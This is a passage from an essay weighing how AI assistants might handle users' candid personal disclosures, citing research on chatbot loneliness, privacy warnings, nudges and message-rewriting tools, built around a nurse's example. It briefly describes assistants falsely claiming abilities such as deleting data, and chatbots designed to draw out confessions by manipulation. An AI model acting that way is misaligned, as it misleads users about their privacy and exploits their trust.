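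A single piece of advice to be less candid doesn't interfere with a user, because she is free to ignore it. But the pressure grows if the assistant repeats the advice or gives her vaguer help until she stops confiding in it. Even one remark may make her feel that she has said something improper, and she may have turned to a machine to avoid that feeling.

Now suppose she believes that only the machine can ever see her message. Her decision to tell the machine did not include telling a company, so correcting her respects the choice she was trying to make.

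A mistake matters this much only if the person would have acted differently had she known the truth. Someone who thinks the company keeps deleted chats for 20 days when it keeps them for 30 would probably have said the same thing. The nurse would probably not have mentioned her drinking if she had known that her employer could read the account.

The experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest that privacy is not most people's main reason for choosing a machine. People who chose the AI expected it to be more confidential than a stranger (d = 0.51), but they expected a much larger difference in judgment (d = 1.17). Expectations about judgment also predicted the choice more strongly (odds ratio 2.25, compared with 1.36 for confidentiality). Many users might therefore confide just as much after learning who can read their chats. For others, the belief about confidentiality may have been decisive,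 and an assistant usually can't tell which users these are.

Defenders of candor can't consistently appeal to a user's right to choose while keeping quiet about who can read what she confides. Withholding that fact because it could scare her off, and because they think confiding is good for her, is paternalism too. They could still argue that silence produces better results overall, but they would have to count the jobs and licences that users lose because nobody told them. Model specifications that warn against paternalism don't support this kind of silence either.

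If the nurse knows who can read her account, the assistant should go straight to helping her with the letter. It can also tell her about the alternative-to-discipline program and warn her that stopping suddenly after heavy drinking can be dangerous. If she says that at least nobody will ever see this, it should correct her, then drop the subject once she understands.

### Whether confiding makes people worse off

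One objection is that confiding in machines may harm people even when they know who can read the chats. In their Character.AI survey, Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. More disclosure went with lower well-being among companionship users (a coefficient of about −0.30) and slightly higher well-being among other users (0.08).

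Only 11.8% of participants said companionship was their main purpose, so the second figure comes from a small group. The pattern also wasn't significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their relationships with chatbots. Because the survey questioned participants only once, it can't show whether confiding in companions makes people unhappy or unhappy people seek them out.

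For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 439 users twice, about a year apart. How much people disclosed at the start did not directly predict their later well-being, and it did not predict heavier chatbot use. But people who were disclosing more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Each link was about 0.15 standard deviations. Multiplied together, they imply that a person who disclosed one standard deviation more would be expected to have well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route.

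Even that small figure may not be an effect of disclosure, because the researchers measured disclosure, time with others and well-being in the same survey. Someone who becomes depressed might withdraw from friends and then tell the chatbot more. About 63% of the original participants didn't return, and those who did had started out less happy, although the researchers adjusted for this.

Loneliness and chatbot use may well increase each other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in which lonelier people turned to chatbots more and chatbot use was followed by greater loneliness. According to 404 Media, the study covered more than 2,000 people, and the effects were small and about equal in each direction.

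One experiment makes the objection harder to dismiss. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation with an AI every day for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Those who talked to the AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the experiment involved 12,365 people, and that the AI group ate more meals alone and saw less of friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

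These people confided because researchers asked them to, and the benefits of AI support seem to depend on choosing it. But *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which 306 people gave up AI. They became less lonely and socialized more than the 319 people in the control group. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study in which 296 new university students spent two weeks either texting a random fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only texting a fellow student reduced loneliness.

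None of these three experiments isolates candor, which would require comparing people who confided in an AI with people who talked to it just as often about impersonal things. The longest study by Shi and colleagues comes closest. They worked with OpenAI to assign 981 people to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. In the personal group, the share willing to discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share willing to discuss them with a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Neither share changed much in the impersonal group. Yet the assigned topic had no significant effect on loneliness or on how much people socialized.

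This evidence is a good reason for companies not to encourage daily confiding, and for assistants to care whether a user has other people to talk to. Shi and colleagues suggest that an assistant could encourage users who confide in it to reach out to people as well. Defenders of candor can accept that, since asking the nurse whether she has a friend she trusts doesn't imply she should have kept quiet. The experiments don't show that discouraging a particular admission would make anyone less lonely.

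### Privacy when the listener seems like a friend

Some philosophers would say that the nurse loses privacy even if she confides willingly and nothing bad comes of it. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, combine three accounts of what privacy is:

- On the access account, a person has less privacy whenever someone else acquires information about her, including information she gave freely.
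- On the control account, she has less privacy when she can't decide who gets the information or what they do with it. She exercises control by choosing to confide, but may have little afterwards.
- On the account known as contextual integrity, privacy depends on the norms of a setting. People expect a doctor to learn what patients choose to say, so a doctor who could read minds would break that norm even if no patient came to harm.

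Conversational AI is distinctive, in their view, because of how it obtains information. A security camera records whatever happens in front of it, but a chatbot can build trust with people and invite them to reciprocate, and the company behind it may keep what they reveal. Users may therefore confide in a chatbot as they would in a friend, even though what they say has a very different set of readers.

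Register and colleagues think more than safety is at stake. People care about how others see them, which affects how they see themselves. They may also value knowing more about themselves than anyone else does. An assistant that remembers years of confessions could erode that advantage, even if the company behind it never used them against anyone.

When only the machine has the information, the extent of this loss depends on whether the machine counts as an observer. Register and colleagues distinguish weak access, in which a system acquires information, from strong access, in which someone perceives or understands it. An AI might have strong access if understanding is enough, but perhaps not if consciousness is necessary. If it has only weak access and nobody else can see the data, it could provide what they call "accessless" care, in which a patient reveals everything and no one is there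 to judge. On this view, such a chatbot could protect privacy better than a human therapist does.

Register and colleagues' framework therefore most strongly supports leaving candor alone when no one else can read the conversation. When a company can read it, they identify a drawback but don't claim that it outweighs the benefits overall. An informed user can decide that good advice is worth some loss of privacy, but not if the assistant's friendly manner has led her to overlook that loss.

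### The provider's interest

Leaving candor alone also suits the companies that run assistants. People who confide may come back more often, and what they reveal can help train models or, on some services, select ads. Register and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to make their systems seem human, because this increases engagement. These companies therefore have a financial reason to say that they are only respecting their users' choices, whether or not that is true.

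That doesn't refute the argument, which could be sound even if companies like it for bad reasons. But it does mean that we have to distinguish accepting candor from soliciting it. Register and colleagues contrast willing disclosure with disclosure that a system obtains by manipulation, for example by exaggerating its own needs so that the user reveals more. A company that designs its assistant to extract confessions can't defend the result as the user's free choice.

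The same warmth can comfort people and draw them in, so it is hard to decide how much to limit it. In the research that Knowledge at Wharton describes, the empathetic chatbot did the most to relieve loneliness. In the month-long study by Shi and colleagues, people whose AI expressed more empathy were also more likely to come to prefer discussing personal issues with an AI. A rule against warmth would take away much of what makes confiding helpful.

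A more workable rule is for the assistant to ask for personal details only when it needs them to help with what the user wants. It could ask the nurse how much she drinks before advising her how to stop safely, but it should not ask about her marriage just to keep her talking.

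## The case for warning users

In 1996, Weisband and Kiesler suggested that instructions and consent statements on a computer might need "stronger admonishments" to make people take the risk of answering as seriously as they do elsewhere. Consent statements could, for example, correct the impression that answers vanish once someone types them.

But they doubted that new wording would be enough. They saw the unusual candor of computer scientists, who presumably knew the risks, as a sign of habituation, in which people get so used to a risk or a warning that they stop responding to it.

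### Consent to an audience

People who confide in someone choose their listener as well as what to say. Weisband and Kiesler mention six assistants at William Morris, the talent agency, who lost their jobs after their candid emails about their bosses went to an administrator by mistake. The assistants had chosen to be frank only with each other. Likewise, a nurse who thinks only a machine will see her message hasn't agreed to share it with her hospital.

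If someone doesn't realize she is being overheard, anyone who knows has a reason to tell her. If a woman is talking about her drinking and a colleague sees that her phone is still on a call with her manager, he should tell her, even though she is an adult who can decide what to reveal. The company behind an AI assistant has more reason to warn users than the colleague has to warn her, because it keeps the record of their conversations, designed the friendly interface that helps them forget others may read it, and may profit from what they disclose.

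Users do make this mistake, though they also confide for other reasons. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarizes a survey by Liu and colleagues, which asked 846 adults in China about using language models for health advice. Many disclosed personal information despite serious privacy concerns, partly for convenience and partly because they believed, sometimes wrongly, that the model would keep it confidential. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, so their candor doesn't come from thinking the chats are trivial.

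Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, argues that people who say they value privacy and then give it away are mostly uncertain about the risks rather than inconsistent. If so, telling them who can read a chat should help. But *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots designed to extract personal details and found a large gap between how aware people were of privacy risks and what they disclosed, so information alone may not be enough for some people.

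### Therapists, researchers and police

In other professions that depend on frankness, the person asking for information already gives a warning, normally before asking. Therapists usually explain before treatment that what patients say is confidential, with exceptions such as a serious threat to someone's life. Researchers tell people who will see their data before asking them to take part. In many countries, police officers must warn suspects before questioning them that their words may become evidence.

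An assistant's position is closest to a therapist's, since both need frank answers to help. A therapist who didn't tell clients about the exceptions to confidentiality might hear more, but few people would think that justified the omission.

It is less clear how much of a warning people understand. Many suspects talk after a caution, which could mean that they understood it and chose to talk, or that they didn't understand it. Researchers have similar doubts about consent forms. *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) notes that participants differ in how well they understand research information, and that experts still disagree about how much detail a form should contain. Privacy policies, the usual form of notice online, are worse. Waldman (2018) describes them as confusing, inconspicuous and inscrutable.

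The timing of consent may matter too. In an experiment on consent to a sensitive interview, Singer found hints that asking for a signature beforehand put people on their guard, and that researchers got better data by asking afterwards, though the effects were neither large nor consistent. That gives researchers a reason to delay the form, but it gives anyone who wants people to be on their guard a reason to put the notice first.

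### Experiments on promises and cues

Survey researchers have mostly tested promises of confidentiality, which are the opposite of warnings but also tell people who will see their answers. *Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer and colleagues, 1995) pooled these experiments and found that stronger promises improved response slightly when the questions were sensitive, but not in general. In one experiment, Dillman, Singer and Clark sent census questionnaires to 30,000 households, and varying the promise made no significant difference to how many came back. The questions came from the short census form, so few people had much to hide.

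Promises of confidentiality can backfire. *Strangers on a Plane* (John, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2011) cites studies in which people who were promised confidentiality were less willing to complete a questionnaire. A promise makes answering safer, but it also reminds people that answering could be risky. If the questions are dull, people may notice only the reminder. Similarly, the American Marketing Association's *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (2023) describes research in which privacy notices made consumers feel more vulnerable, although most managers expected the notices to reassure consumers.

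John and colleagues' experiments show how easily people misjudge risk. In one, 200 students answered 15 questions about behaviors such as using cocaine and spying on someone's email. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of three versions of the survey page. One had the university's crest and an official title, another was plain, and the third had a cartoon devil and the title "How BAD Are U???" in red. On average, students admitted to 17% of the behaviors on the official page, 21% on the plain page and 28% on the devil page. Yet 30 other students who saw both the official and devil pages rated the devil page as much less secure.

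Another experiment, with 769 participants, tested whether thinking about privacy would remove the effect. Before the survey, some participants practiced spotting phishing emails, which try to trick people into revealing information such as passwords. The others looked at pictures of fish and guessed which species were endangered. In the fish group, the average admission rate was 33% on the devil page and 29% on the official one. The page made no significant difference among participants who had practiced spotting phishing.

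These results support warnings, because a casual page made people less guarded without making them safer, and an assistant's chatty manner might do the same. But people learned nothing about the survey from the phishing task. It may just have made them more worried, and it didn't significantly reduce admissions overall. John and colleagues caution that making people think about privacy won't necessarily lead them to disclose only when it is in their interest. People who are already too guarded could become more so.

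A good warning would make people hold back when a reader could harm them and leave everyone else as frank as before. These experiments can't show whether any notice does that, because they didn't compare people whose readers could harm them with people whose readers couldn't.

Notices may also stop working quickly. In experiments from 2013, Adjerid et al. found that people judged privacy notices by comparison, so a notice's effect could change while the actual risk stayed the same. Simple misdirections unrelated to the risk could also weaken the effect. The title of a related article, *Gone in 15 Seconds* (Acquisti, Adjerid and Brandimarte, 2013), suggests that a notice's influence can be short-lived.

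Privacy controls may make people feel so in control of their information that they reveal much more and end up less safe. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein call this the control paradox in *Misplaced Confidences*. A warning that links to the privacy settings could therefore increase disclosure if changing a setting makes people feel safer than they are.

### Warnings inside chatbots

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tested a just-in-time warning on ten computer science students. The students summarized documents and drafted emails in an imitation of ChatGPT. In a second session, whenever they tried to send names, addresses or similar identifiers, a panel interrupted them and offered to disguise the information.

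Without the panel, eight of the ten showed no sign of thinking about privacy. With it, eight of the nine who tried to send a substantial amount of sensitive material disguised at least some of it. One student stopped disguising details after switching off the chatbot's memory and its use of chats for training, which looks like an example of the control paradox.

The panel was designed to ignore some sensitive information, including health and financial details. Only one student looked for details it had missed. Four others noticed or suspected such details but did nothing about them. The panel would have ignored the nurse's remark about drinking, and she might have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the remark was safe.

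The study was small, and because every student used the panel in the second session, practice may explain some of the change. The tasks also supplied the sensitive details, and students may treat an invented social security number differently from a secret of their own.

Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, ran a longer test during people's ordinary chatbot use. They gave 45 frequent users a browser extension that used a second AI model to check each exchange for 14 kinds of problem, from invented facts to exposed private information. The extension recorded problems silently for a week, then showed warnings for another week.

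Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants said the tool had made them more aware of potential harms, but only six said it had made privacy risks more visible. The group's average concern about privacy fell from 3.22 to 2.71 on a five-point scale, although the drop was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants rated about two thirds of all warnings helpful, but only 8 of the 18 privacy warnings they rated.

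Behavior changed less than awareness did. Participants challenged or checked the chatbot after 8.7% of problem replies in the first week and 10.8% in the second, but the difference wasn't significant. This is only indirect evidence about privacy warnings, because the study measured whether people questioned the chatbot, not whether they told it less. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". A privacy warning could have a similar side effect if users took its absence as a sign that nobody else can read the chat.

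By default, the extension also sent ChatGPT conversations to one of Anthropic's models for checking, and Claude conversations to one of OpenAI's. Participants had agreed to this, but a tool that warns people about unseen readers should preferably not add another.

### Reminders that the listener is not human

Lawmakers have so far paid more attention to notices that remind people they are talking to a machine. These notices don't correct mistaken beliefs about who else can read the conversation, as a warning about audience would. The nurse already knows that she is typing to a machine, and that may be why she is being so frank.

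California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test, and that companies may prefer to give the notice anyway because users could sue. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires it by default to remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The reminder doesn't have to mention who can read the chat. An earlier draft, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have required reminders for users of every age, at the start of each interaction and every three hours after that.

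Reminders that no human is on the other end could make users even more candid, since Gratch and colleagues found that people feared judgment less when they thought they were talking to a computer. A nurse who reads such a reminder may relax, although the danger to her is that someone could read the chat later.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that the reminders may also hurt some of the people they are meant to protect. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes the paper. People who seek out a chatbot for conversation already know what it is, so a reminder may do little to reduce their risk. It could also worsen an isolated person's distress by drawing attention to their lack of human companionship.

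The harm from a reminder probably depends on the subject of the conversation. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, a reminder may do more damage when someone has turned to the chatbot out of loneliness than in a less emotional conversation. Campos-Castillo also mentions a young person who died by suicide and who wrote in a final message of wanting to join the chatbot in its reality. A single case can't show that reminders cause such deaths. The two researchers don't reject reminders altogether, but they want studies of how the wording and timing of reminders affect users, including their emotional dependence on chatbots (Michigan State University, 2026).

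The objection to reminding users that a chatbot isn't human applies less strongly to warnings about who can read the chat. A user who learns that her employer can open the chat has a reason to switch accounts, while a lonely user gets nothing new to act on from being told yet again that her companion isn't human. Either kind of notice can still feel like a rejection to someone in distress.

### When to warn

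A notice at sign-up reaches every user without interrupting a chat, but it may come months before the user reveals anything private. Mollaeefar and colleagues found that people tend to reveal private things late in a chat, so they may have forgotten even a notice shown at its start.

The best time to warn a user is just before she sends a sensitive message, but the assistant sees the message only after she sends it, when the company has it too. A warning before then would have to come from software in the app or on her device that checks the text as she types. The assistant can still warn her before it asks a sensitive question. For example, before asking a nurse how much she drinks, it can tell her who might see her answer.

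People may be most open when they are least able to weigh a warning. *The impact of different forms of cognitive scarcity on online privacy disclosure* reports a randomized trial with 969 people in the United Kingdom. Participants disclosed more after a task that tired their self-control, or while they had to hold other information in mind. A nurse writing to her manager after a night shift may be in a similar state. She probably wouldn't take in three paragraphs on data retention, but she might take in one sentence.

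Warnings after a disclosure can also work, at least if people can still take back what they said. Li and colleagues had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews, including uses they had hidden. Afterwards, one group could edit their transcripts freely before submitting them. For another group, software also marked possible identifying details and suggested changes. The number of identifying details fell by 41.2% in the group with the markings, but rose by 2.6% in the group that could only edit.

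With an ordinary assistant, the company already has the user's message by the time a warning appears in response to it. The user can still avoid disclosing more, and she can delete the chat, which may mean the company keeps it for less time. Cofone defends the right to be forgotten with a related argument, that people often learn about a risk only after they have disclosed something.

### False alarms and habituation

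Elangovan and colleagues' extension found problems in 43.9% of replies during the second week. Most participants thought the frequency of warnings was about right, but two weeks is a short time to get tired of them, and the researchers paid people to rate them. Research on security warnings suggests that people become less attentive to a warning the more often they see it.

Deciding which conversations deserve a warning is also hard. In 75% of cases, the extension's model matched the researchers' labels on whether a conversation contained any problem. An independent human annotator matched them in only 71%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what counts as a problem, which a better model wouldn't necessarily resolve.

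It would help to base warnings about who can read a chat on the type of account rather than the content of the message. Suppose 1,000 users mention something that could cost them their jobs, and 100 of them are using work accounts that their employers can read. If everyone sees the warning and a fifth of them hold back, it protects 20 people on work accounts but also silences 180 others whose employers could never have read the chat. If the warning appears only on work accounts, the same 20 people hold back and nobody else does. Showing fewer warnings should also make users slower to start ignoring them.

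An assistant could limit its warnings further by giving one when the subject first becomes risky and warning again only if the person says something that reveals a mistake.

### What an assistant can truthfully say

An assistant often doesn't know who can read the chat. Its training may predate the company's current privacy policy, and it usually can't see whether the user has opted out of having chats used for training or whether an administrator can open their account. If it guesses, it could raise a false alarm or give false reassurance.

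False reassurance is a realistic danger, because models sometimes claim abilities they don't have. Elangovan and colleagues reported such claims among the more common problems in their extension. An assistant that told the nurse "I've deleted that" when it couldn't delete anything would leave her worse off than if it had said nothing.

The company can fix much of this. It could include the account type, the retention period and any administrator access in the background instructions the model receives with each chat. Or the app could display the notice itself, using the account's settings, so that the notice doesn't depend on the model's memory. Neither approach would reveal whether the hospital reads its employees' chats, so the notice should say that the hospital *can* read them, not that it will.

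Without this information, the assistant can still give a conditional warning, such as "if this is a work account". But a notice listing everyone who could conceivably read the chat, including staff reviewers, police, courts and hackers, would mislead users even if it were true, because it would make a remote possibility sound likely. The assistant should name the person who is reasonably likely to read the chat and able to do harm, which for the nurse is her employer.

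A company that profits from candor would also have a conflict of interest in writing warnings against it. Adjerid and colleagues found that notices can nudge people toward disclosing more or less, so a company could satisfy a legal duty to warn with a notice that it knew had no effect. Outsiders could guard against this by testing what users believe after they read the notice. The makers of an independent tool might have better motives, but they would know less about how the company handles data.

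### Who is responsible after a warning

The most serious objection is that warnings shift responsibility to users. Once a company has told people that staff may read their chats, it can treat everything they type as their own choice and change nothing about its practices, much as companies already do with privacy policies.

A warning could count against the nurse later. Judge Rakoff rejected Heppner's claim of privilege partly because his chats with Claude were not confidential. If an assistant had told the nurse plainly that others could read her chats, the hospital's lawyers could cite the warning if she said she had expected privacy. Defenders of warnings can answer that she might well lose that argument even without a warning, and that the warning would at least have given her the chance to keep quiet.

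They can also separate two questions that the objection treats as one. A warning affects whether the nurse knew who could read her chat, but it doesn't settle whether the hospital should be able to read it or whether she had any reasonable alternative. Similarly, if someone puts up a sign at Mill's damaged bridge, the owner still has to repair the bridge. It would be strange to withhold the sign until the repair is done because it might make the owner lazy.

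But the owner might indeed get lazy, which is a good reason to limit what a warning can be used for. A company shouldn't treat a user who carries on after a warning as having agreed to new uses of her data. The warning should also give her a practical option. If she can keep others from reading what she writes only by giving up the help, as when her only computer belongs to her employer, she mostly learns from the warning that she has no good option.

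### One sentence for the nurse

Suppose the nurse has just mentioned her drinking, and the assistant doesn't know what kind of account she is using. It could write:

"If this is a hospital account, the hospital may be able to read what you've told me about drinking, so you may want to continue on a personal account."

This warning identifies the reader who could harm her most, and it is true whichever account she is using. It gives her something to do without suggesting that she was wrong to bring up her drinking. If she already knew about the hospital's access, she has lost only the few seconds it took to read.

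The warning doesn't mention the company's reviewers or the courts, so she may conclude that a personal account is completely private. If she is already on her own phone, the warning may worry her needlessly. It could also scare her into closing the window before she gets any advice about the alternative-to-discipline program or the dangers of withdrawal. The assistant should therefore give that advice in the same reply as the warning, and put the medical danger first if she seems likely to stop drinking abruptly.

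It also comes too late for the message she has already sent. Switching to a personal account would keep the rest of the conversation away from the hospital, but that message would stay in the hospital's account, and she may not be able to remove it.

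## The case for slowing users down or restructuring what they disclose

A user can know who might read a chat and still send more than she meant to because she is focused on getting a letter written. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo argue in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) that what people learn about privacy from a course or a guide may not carry over to when they are trying to get something done. They may overlook the sensitive detail, not know how to protect it, or find that protecting it takes too long. Slowing users down gives them time to notice the detail, and restructuring what they disclose reduces the work of protecting it.

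The interview experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much software can help people remove identifying details. Only 23% of those who edited their transcripts unaided reduced the number of these details, compared with 71% of those whose software pointed them out and offered replacements. Yet the two groups felt about equally in control of their privacy (3.9 and 4.1 out of 5, respectively).

A warning leaves the user to choose between saying something and keeping quiet. A good rewriting tool also offers her a replacement. She loses nothing by accepting it if it serves the task just as well, and she can keep her own words if it doesn't.

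### Pauses and confirmation steps

A pause should help most with things people write on impulse. In *From Facebook Regrets to Facebook Privacy Nudges*, Wang, Leon and colleagues surveyed 492 people who regretted something they had posted on Facebook. People had often posted while angry or excited, and common subjects were drinking, sex and complaints about work. One person lost a job over a photo of hookah smoking.

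The same team then built a nudge, a change to the interface that steers people without limiting their options. It showed users a post's potential audience and delayed publishing the post. In a three-week pilot with 21 users, the nudge had no statistically significant effect on what people posted, though it seemed to help some of them.

A longer field trial, published in 2014, followed 28 users for six weeks. Participants could cancel a post within ten seconds of making it, according to Krsek, Kabra and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures*. Cranor, who worked on the trial, notes in *Conducting Usable Security Studies* that it was also too small to measure a significant change in behavior, but gives examples. One participant who had written a snide remark saw a co-worker's picture among the people who could read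 it and realized that posting it was probably a bad idea. Another cancelled a complaint about being sick.

Participants mostly objected to the delay. Some found it useful, others annoying, and a few considered the nudges unnecessary or intrusive. One doubted that any tool could stop people from embarrassing themselves while upset, because "it's human nature to be stupid sometimes". The pilot also included a nudge about how other people might perceive a post, which mostly annoyed participants. Users would probably react the same way to an assistant that comments on their judgment.

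A delay would be harder to tolerate in a chatbot, because people usually send a chatbot many more messages than they post on Facebook. Suppose a user would want to take back one message in 500. With a ten-second delay on every message, she would wait about 83 minutes in total for each one she had a chance to take back.

Confirmation steps have a similar problem, because people learn to click through them. Cranor describes experiments on dialogs that ask whether to install software, some of it from a suspicious publisher called "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". Researchers tried making people wait, move the mouse across the publisher's name, or type the name before they could continue. All three steps reduced suspicious installations without preventing legitimate ones, though some designs slowed people down.

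The researchers then tested whether people would keep paying attention. They had 872 people dismiss as many dialogs as they could before time ran out, and changed the message partway through. Only 14% of people with an ordinary dialog noticed the change at once, compared with 73% of those who had to type. In a later experiment, a dialog that combined a delay with an animation became less effective as people saw it more often, while dialogs that required typing or swiping remained effective.

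A step seems to stay effective, then, if it makes people deal with the important fact. For the nurse, a button labeled "Send from my hospital account" would be better than one labeled "OK", although a click demands less attention than typing. Showing the button only when a message contains something risky would also make sense.

Friction can also work by confusing people. In another study that Cranor describes, most users obeyed a security warning in the Firefox 3 browser because they couldn't figure out the four steps for getting past it. They were safer, but they hadn't made an informed choice. An assistant that made its "send anyway" button hard to find would move toward hard paternalism.

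A reflective question is gentler, but its wording matters. "Are you sure you want to share this?" suggests that the nurse has done something wrong. "Do you want your manager to know about the drinking?" helps with the letter, because the assistant needs to know what to include. But if the assistant asks, it has already received her message, so the question can only help her keep the information from her manager.

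Researchers don't seem to have tested a simple delay in an AI assistant. Nezhad and colleagues came closest with a privacy panel they gave to computer science students, but the panel combined an interruption with a rewriting tool, so the study can't isolate the interruption's effect.

### Rewriting a message before it leaves

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rescriber*, describe a browser extension that rewrites messages to ChatGPT. Their example is Nova, a student in South Korea who wants advice about a party. She and her friend Jennie are both 20, and Jennie is allergic to alcohol. The process has five steps:

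1. **Detect the sensitive details.** When Nova stops typing, a language model looks for personal information such as names, ages, places and health conditions, and the extension highlights what it finds.
2. **Judge whether the task needs them.** Rescriber leaves this to the user. Nova keeps the allergy, which is the reason for her question, and keeps Korea because the advice depends on local customs.
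3. **Propose a replacement.** The extension can swap "Jennie" for the placeholder "NAME1", or generalize "20 years old" to "young adults".
4. **Let the user decide.** Nova accepts or rejects each change, and can see the exact text that ChatGPT will receive.
5. **Restore the details.** ChatGPT's answer refers to NAME1, and the extension puts "Jennie" back when it displays the answer. The list that links names to placeholders stays on Nova's computer.

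A placeholder can replace a detail that the task doesn't depend on. If the task needs a rough version of the detail, a generalization works better. For example, someone who wants a one-day itinerary in New York can say that she is staying near Central Park instead of giving her address. Numbering the placeholders helps the chatbot tell people apart. The panel in the study by Nezhad and colleagues could insert fake names, but it used the same one for everyone, so the chatbot couldn't distinguish between them.

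Zhou and colleagues tested Rescriber with 12 ChatGPT users, all of whom already had privacy concerns. Each participant tried it on a task supplied by the researchers and on a prompt of their own. Participants were satisfied with ChatGPT's answer in 49 of 58 attempts. They were satisfied less often when using their own prompts (25 of 32) than when doing the supplied tasks (24 of 26).

The researchers also had GPT-4o compare answers to the original and rewritten prompts, on a scale where 3 meant equally good and lower scores meant the answer to the original was better. Scores for content averaged between 2.7 and 2.9 for most tasks, but 2.4 for analyzing a table of data, where the many placeholders made the table hard to interpret. These scores somewhat overstate how good the answers to rewritten prompts were, because the comparison included only attempts that had already satisfied the user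 and so left out the cases where rewriting probably did the most damage.

Li and colleagues also found little loss of quality in their experiment. Interview answers averaged 4.95 with suggested edits and 4.92 with no editing, on a scale from 0 to 8 that combined relevance, clarity and specificity. Participants sometimes improved on the suggestions. When the software generalized "Bay Area" to "a major city", one person changed it to "Northern California", which gave the researchers more detail while still hiding the exact place.

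### What people change and what they keep

People reject some suggestions, often for good reasons. Krsek and colleagues asked 21 Reddit users to try a disclosure detector on two of their own posts. The participants agreed with 58% of its detections but changed only 15% of the passages it flagged. Even so, 82% said they would like to use it outside the study or would recommend it.

Participants rated the details they kept as especially important to the meaning and the ones they changed as especially risky, which would explain the apparent contradiction in those figures. Informed choices should look roughly like this. The share of details a tool removes is therefore a poor measure of its success, since a tool that deleted everything would score 100%.

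The students in the study by Nezhad and colleagues were similarly selective. Three disguised everything the panel flagged, five disguised only some of it, and the other two sent it unchanged. Most considered whether the chatbot needed a detail, and some kept details because they feared a less accurate answer. One of them was relieved to find that removing details hadn't affected the answer. A participant in the Rescriber study had the same experience after removing some health information. These are only two people, but users may often overestimate how much an assistant needs to know.

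Users may also overestimate how much a small change protects them. One student thought leaving out the name at the top of a document should be enough. Krsek and colleagues cite research suggesting that three demographic attributes can identify about 83% of Americans. The nurse's manager would need even less information, since few people on the ward will have missed the same shifts.

People who disclose the most may benefit less. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the quarter of participants who had disclosed the fewest identifying details started with an average of 3.5 and removed 62% of them. The quarter who had disclosed the most started with 13.3 and removed only 36%, which left far more in their transcripts. Perhaps more of those details mattered to their answers, or they got tired of reviewing them.

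### Asking only for what the task needs

An assistant can also limit disclosure by asking for less. This is the least intrusive form of restructuring because it doesn't interrupt users or change what they write. It resembles data minimization, the principle in European privacy law that an organization should process only the personal data it needs for its purpose.

Nezhad and colleagues suggest how a chatbot might do this. When one student said he was about to share some emails and wanted their tone classified, the chatbot could have asked for only the body of each email and told him to leave out the senders' details. Likewise, if the nurse says only that she needs a letter about missed shifts, the assistant can ask which dates to mention and whether she wants to give a reason, without asking what happened.

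The interviews by Li and colleagues show how much a chatbot's questions affect what people disclose. The researchers wanted detailed answers, so they instructed their chatbot to draw out "a concrete personal story". Participants who received suggestions edited 48% of their messages about their education, but almost none of their messages in the later parts of the interview. If the chatbot had asked only for their level of education, many of them would have had much less to remove.

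An assistant can still be kind under this rule, as long as it doesn't follow a sympathetic remark with a personal question whose answer wouldn't change its advice.

The rule is harder to apply when someone just wants to talk, because no separate task determines what the assistant needs to know. It can also be too narrow. A person who asks for help with sleep may not realize that alcohol is relevant, and an assistant that never asks about it could give poor advice. The assistant can explain why it is asking and accept a rough answer. The rule also doesn't address details that people volunteer, as the nurse did with her drinking.

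### Where rewriting and delay fall short

Most of these tools look for identifying details, but the most damaging part of a message is often what the person admits. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the later questions covered uses of AI that participants had hidden. People who received suggestions edited at most 2.3% of their messages in that part of the interview, partly because the software looked for details such as names, dates and schools. Removing those details makes a transcript harder to trace, but anyone who does trace it will still find the admission.

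Removing a name from the text also does little if the account still identifies the user. The nurse's hospital could read "I've been drinking before work" and look up who sent it. And the experiment with simulated patients showed that a language model can often infer facts a person never states.

Tools can also look for sensitive topics. Rescriber flags health information, and Nezhad and colleagues mention another tool, Casper, that warns users about sensitive subjects. Some of the Reddit users wanted the detector to catch mentions of addiction and illegal activity. But the person often needs help with the sensitive topic itself, and then a placeholder can't replace it.

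#### The detector as another reader

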